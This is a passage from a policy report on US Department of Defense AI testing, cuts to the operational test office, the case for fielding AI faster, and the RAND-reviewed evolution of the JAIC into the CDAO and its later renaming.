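Two Department of Defense guidebooks followed in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and a similar volume (Department of Defense, 2025) covers autonomous systems. Such guidance is generally optional.

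The science of testing has moved more slowly. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, on the Department of Defense's website, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging."

The 2024 manual also has a large gap. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. DoD promised to extend the manual once test procedures for these had matured. Meanwhile, Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used Claude in combat through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Other offices may have tested Claude for this purpose, but the manual as issued gave them no procedure for it.

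### Cuts at the operational test office

The office that wrote the manual then lost most of its staff. The armed services run operational tests, and this office independently reviews their plans and results. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within a week. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and nonessential work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

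The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO reported that the office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. Some programs had finished testing, and DoD had canceled or merged others, so the staffing cuts do not explain the whole decline.

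GAO concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had less capacity to oversee even the programs that remained. Staff told GAO that they now had too many programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any weapon where this had happened. Former officials were less concerned in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). They expected that the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not.

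GAO was examining weapons in general, so its findings are only indirect evidence about AI. But according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which could make it harder to extend the manual to generative AI. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), citing another GAO review, reports that a separate office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

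Outsiders can also see less of the test results. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), members of the armed services committees complained that DoD had removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31. They also wrote that DoD had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations from 2025. The members were arguing against the cuts, but Terrill (2026) also reported that the public reports had ended, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

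### The case for fielding sooner

On January 9, 2026, DoD issued three memos that made speed central to its AI plans, as described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend.

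The concern about delay is reasonable. In 2025, GAO found that DoD's major weapon programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. A flawed system can also be better than none, as Tarraf and colleagues accepted. Suppose 100 drones attack a base whose crew can stop 20 unaided, and an AI-guided defense would stop 60. With that defense, 40 drones would get through instead of 80.

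This argument depends on knowing how flawed the system is. The commander needs some evidence that the defense will stop about 60 drones and needs to know how often it will fire at friendly aircraft. Testing provides both. The case for speed therefore supports testing faster, or accepting a lower standard in some uses, but it is a poor reason to field a system without measuring its faults.

DoD could run some tests faster without learning less from them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended that DoD adapt its test-safety rules to AI and uncrewed systems (CNAS (2025)). If a drone crashes on an empty test range, DoD loses only the drone, so testers can try dangerous maneuvers earlier.

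## Strategy, the Joint AI Center and the AI workforce

The RAND team wanted the JAIC to coordinate DoD's work on testing but doubted that the center had enough power to coordinate anything across the department. Tarraf and colleagues found that DoD had given the JAIC the job of spreading AI everywhere without the authority, standing or long-term funding the job required.

### A large mission with few powers

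Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, set up the JAIC in a memo of June 27, 2018. (Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, is a different person.) He placed it under DoD's chief information officer and told other offices to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. In its 2018 AI strategy, DoD promised to use AI to transform all its functions.

The JAIC could not direct other offices' spending or stop a project that conflicted with the strategy. If the Army and the Navy each planned a $20 million program to predict engine failures, for example, the JAIC could suggest that they share data and software, but if either refused, it could do little more than record the duplication.

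Even keeping a record of AI projects was difficult, because DoD had no consistent rule for what counted as one. Its budgets did not list AI separately when it was a small part of a larger system, so an aircraft upgrade could include millions of dollars of machine learning that the JAIC never heard about.

The JAIC started with $93 million, and DoD requested $268 million for fiscal year 2020, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. The RAND team said it had no basis for judging whether the amount was right. It was more concerned about how long the funding would continue, since companies that had adopted AI widely had committed funds for years, generally in rising amounts. The team could not determine whether the JAIC was able to submit its own request for DoD's five-year budget plan.

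Most of the JAIC's initial staff were officers on loan from the armed services for six months, and at the time of the interviews the center expected to lose 70% of its personnel. It had secured 75 posts for 2020, and the next group of officers would stay for a year. Many people applied for its policy jobs but few for the technical ones.

Officials elsewhere in government disagreed about what the JAIC was for. Some wanted an agency with real power over AI projects, while others wanted a small center of expertise that might, for example, set testing standards. The officials were more enthusiastic about its plan for shared tools, data and standards than about its choice of individual projects. Tarraf and colleagues thought DoD itself needed a clearer idea of what it wanted the JAIC to be, so better publicity would not end the confusion.

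### Strategies without measures

DoD's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics. The RAND team wanted them to track progress and keep expectations realistic, and because leaders are more likely to keep supporting a long effort if they can see what it has achieved. For example, an office cannot show that AI has halved the time it takes to process a travel claim unless it knows how long claims took before.

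The Army and the Air Force had each published an annex to the strategy, but neither annex included such measures. The Army concentrated on operational AI, while the Air Force concentrated on the data, infrastructure and skills that any use of AI would need. Different services may well need different plans, but without common measures DoD's leaders could not tell which plan was working better.

The services had also set up their own AI organizations. A one-star general led the Army's, a two-star admiral led the Navy's and a senior civilian led the Marines'. A captain, a fairly junior officer, helped lead the Air Force's, and the team took this as a sign that the service was not seriously trying to centralize. The Army group's powers seemed limited, and the team could not establish what powers the other three had.

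### Two ways to close the gap

In recommendation S-1, Tarraf and colleagues advised DoD to match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI, and offered two ways to do so.

Under the first option, the JAIC would gain authority over the services' budgets and workforce for AI. It could refuse to fund one of the two engine programs, or require the Army and the Navy to run a joint one. This would be the most direct way to give the JAIC powers that fit its job. It also resembled the approach companies had described to RAND's team, in which executives ordered the spread of AI and set up a central team to lead it.

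The drawback was that Congress would probably have to agree, and it had just reduced central control. A reform that took effect in February 2018 split DoD's central acquisition office in two and returned much of its power to the services. The team conceded that DoD is more like a conglomerate whose divisions are used to running themselves than like one large company. A central office with control of the money could also cancel a program it understood less well than the service running it.

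The second option would leave more control with the services. Each would create or strengthen a central body to coordinate its own AI investments, and the JAIC's director would chair a council with one representative from each service. DoD could do this without a new law, and decisions would stay closer to the people who knew the equipment. But the JAIC still could not overrule a service. It would have to take disputes to the deputy secretary, so the arrangement's success would depend on that person's interest in AI.

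With either option, the team wanted the JAIC's director to present to the deputy secretary's main management forum at least once a year.

The team also described a slower fallback, in which the JAIC would set policy and standards, build expertise and spread good practice. The team considered this work probably necessary but unlikely to produce rapid progress across DoD. The fallback was close to what some of the officials had wanted from the JAIC, and it would have avoided a conflict with the services.

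The central role was meant to be temporary. If AI spread successfully, each part of DoD would eventually manage its own AI, and the JAIC might no longer be needed. The team expected that to take ten years or more.

### Road maps and reviews

Recommendations T-1 to T-4 would apply whichever structure DoD chose. In T-1, the team advised the JAIC to write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics. Because "scaling AI" was too vague a goal to plan around, they suggested spending the first five years scaling enterprise AI while building the infrastructure and habits that harder uses would require. Yearly targets would produce some early successes and let the JAIC see when to change course.

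Tarraf and colleagues admitted that this was less exciting than AI for combat. Two officials told them that senior military leaders were pressing officials to work only on operational AI. Another official thought DoD's bureaucracy resisted changes to warfighting less than changes to office procedures. If that official was right, this resistance might have outweighed the technical ease of starting with office procedures.

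Under T-2, each service's AI organization would produce a similar road map. Under T-3, the JAIC would review AI investments across DoD once or twice a year with the services, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of research and acquisition. They would look for gaps and for money that DoD could use better elsewhere. T-4 was a workshop, also held once or twice a year, where technical leaders could compare their programs and learn from one another's failures. DoD could easily hold the workshop under any structure, but the review would achieve little unless someone had the power to act on its findings.

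The team said the missing metrics should cover how widely people use AI, what difference it makes, and whether DoD has the skills and infrastructure to support it, but did not supply the metrics themselves. Officials later gave user counts for GenAI.mil, which address only the first of these.

### Reception and the sponsor's interest

RAND published the report on December 17, 2019. Inside Defense led with the strategy's lack of clear goals and the JAIC's lack of power. *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?*, in Defense News, concluded that it did not. That went further than the RAND team, which had called the strategy "far-reaching" and objected mainly that nobody could measure progress toward its goals.

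DoD does not appear to have replied publicly. FedScoop ended its article with Jack Shanahan's prediction that 2020 would be a "breakout year" for fielding AI, but he made it in September, before the report came out.

The JAIC sponsored a study that recommended giving the JAIC more power, so S-1 deserves careful scrutiny. Several things count against a simple charge of bias. The second option would have left the services in control of their own AI spending. The team also criticized the JAIC for having no road map and no precise objective. And it drew its case for a strong central team largely from companies, which had no obvious stake in the JAIC's place within DoD, although some of them sold AI or consulting services to the department.

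The outside review is less reassuring. Frank Kendall once ran the acquisition office that Congress later split, so he may have been more sympathetic to central control than a reviewer from one of the services would have been.

The evidence from companies also has limits, because a chief executive can usually order a division to cooperate, whereas the armed services have their own leaders, budgets and supporters in Congress. The warning against decentralizing too early came from a single interviewee. Most importantly, the team assumed in both options that the JAIC should remain at the center of DoD's AI work. It did not compare these options with giving the mission to another office, and it left other arrangements to further study. The evidence that the JAIC's powers did not fit its mission is therefore stronger than the evidence that the JAIC was the right office to receive more powers.

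### Finding and keeping AI workers

DoD had no agreed definition of an AI worker and no job category for one, so it could not count its AI workers or find them in a single list. People with AI skills worked as operations researchers, program analysts, engineers and scientists. The Army and Navy were considering a separate AI occupation for uniformed personnel, but the Air Force and Marines were not.

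Tarraf and colleagues disagreed with some officials who treated AI, software, cybersecurity and data science as more or less the same field. Companies were retraining software engineers to develop machine-learning systems, but the team did not think this would make them machine-learning experts. Companies also needed people to build applications and manage projects. The mix of staff DoD needed would depend on how much AI it built itself. If it bought most of its AI, it would need fewer researchers and more managers who could judge a vendor's claims.

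DoD hired slowly and could not match private-sector pay. One official said the Army had fewer than 500 data scientists, and another said that less than 5% of Air Force personnel had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some officials saw little chance of promotion in technical careers. Most officials were still optimistic that important and interesting work would attract people. As evidence, they cited the Defense Digital Service, a DoD technology team that had recruited top candidates despite lower pay.

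Officials in charge of personnel policy were less worried. They thought the services could already use special hiring rules and pay incentives to recruit AI workers. The RAND team doubted that these were enough for DoD's needs.

In recommendation S-4, the team advised DoD to embrace "permeability" and an appropriate level of openness. AI workers in industry expected to change jobs or employers every two to four years, while DoD careers usually lasted longer and followed a set path. The team wanted people to be able to move between active duty, the reserves, civilian government, industry and universities, and to get credit for what they had learned elsewhere. Universities already kept AI faculty by offering part-time tenured posts and long sabbaticals. DoD had a few programs of its own, most of them small, including a new Marine Corps program that let civilians volunteer their cyber skills.

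Short stays work well only if people can start quickly. Some interviewees said that getting access to DoD data could take most of a year, and understanding the data up to six months more. If access took nine months and understanding the data took six, a specialist who came for two years would have nine months left to use it. Frequent moves between the DoD and industry also create conflicts of interest, for example when a manager who buys software hopes to return to the company that sells it.

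The team favored openness, arguing that an important mission cannot attract many people if those who work on it are not allowed to talk about it. The team did not specify what DoD should make public, a difficult decision for a department with so much secret work.

DoD's long, complex and costly purchasing process was also a barrier for startups. DoD had created offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit to make contracts easier, but interviewees generally agreed that the problems persisted.

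### From the JAIC to the CDAO

Congress raised the JAIC's standing in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 by having its director report to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer (Stanford HAI, *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*). It also told the defense secretary to give the director an agency head's authority to buy what the center needed (Wifcon, *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*), with a limit of $75 million (C4ISRNET, *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center*, 2020).

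The new reporting line matches the team's call for more visibility. The buying authority was much narrower than the team's first option, because it let the JAIC sign its own contracts but gave it no control over the services' budgets. The match does not show that the RAND report influenced Congress, since the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018, was also working on military AI at the time.

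On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO to succeed the JAIC. Like the JAIC, it would report directly to the deputy secretary. The CDAO took charge of policy and strategy for both data and AI, and it was to provide shared infrastructure and expand proven tools selectively. The duties listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) do not include control of the services' AI budgets. Joining data and AI in one office fit the RAND team's view that poor data held back AI, but the CDAO's powers were closer to the fallback option than to the first.

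On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, by then retired, said the move signaled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. The CDAO (2025) said it would speed up AI adoption, and supporters wanted closer links between researchers and the people who put the research to use.

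Shanahan's concern had a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit had once reported to the same undersecretary, and senior officials reportedly thought this had reduced its influence. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the defense secretary.

GenAI.mil nevertheless spread rapidly after the move, so putting AI in many offices evidently did not require a direct line to the deputy secretary. This fits the team's advice to begin with enterprise AI. But an optional website is much easier to spread than a change in how the services invest. The platform also had Hegseth's support, and the companies had told the RAND team that strong backing from the top mattered.

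### The 2026 strategy and the office's new name

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Feinberg's August 2025 memo gave the undersecretary, Emil Michael, 60 days to produce a new AI strategy. The strategy came out in January 2026 as one of the three memos that emphasized speed. It was six pages long and centered on seven "Pace-Setting Projects," according to Breaking Defense. Named projects are easier to track than the 2018 promise to transform every function. But unless DoD also measured its starting point, it could finish all seven without knowing how far AI had spread or whether it had improved the department's work.

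At the same time, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, Hegseth placed the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and DoD's main advanced research agency in one group under Michael. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the reason for bringing them together but expected friction because their roles overlapped. In 2019, the RAND team had found similar confusion about the JAIC's role.

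Staffing is harder to follow. An organization chart from the CDAO (2025) includes a unit for managing digital talent, which could help DoD track that talent better than it did in 2019. But in February 2026 GAO found the responsible-AI office mostly unstaffed, although Oliverio reported that the office had held its role since 2022. The vacancies could reflect slow hiring, low pay or a decision to put other work first. Because they are in one small office, they are limited evidence about DoD's AI workforce as a whole.

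On November 13, 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." DoD said the office's existing programs would continue, and the new name did not mark a technical advance.

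The office then removed most of its leaders from its website, leaving only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that DoD would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System and that, according to an anonymous source, several other senior posts were vacant. DoD may restore the information once the reorganization is complete. Until then, companies and potential recruits will find it harder to learn whom they would be working with, contrary to the openness recommended in S-4.
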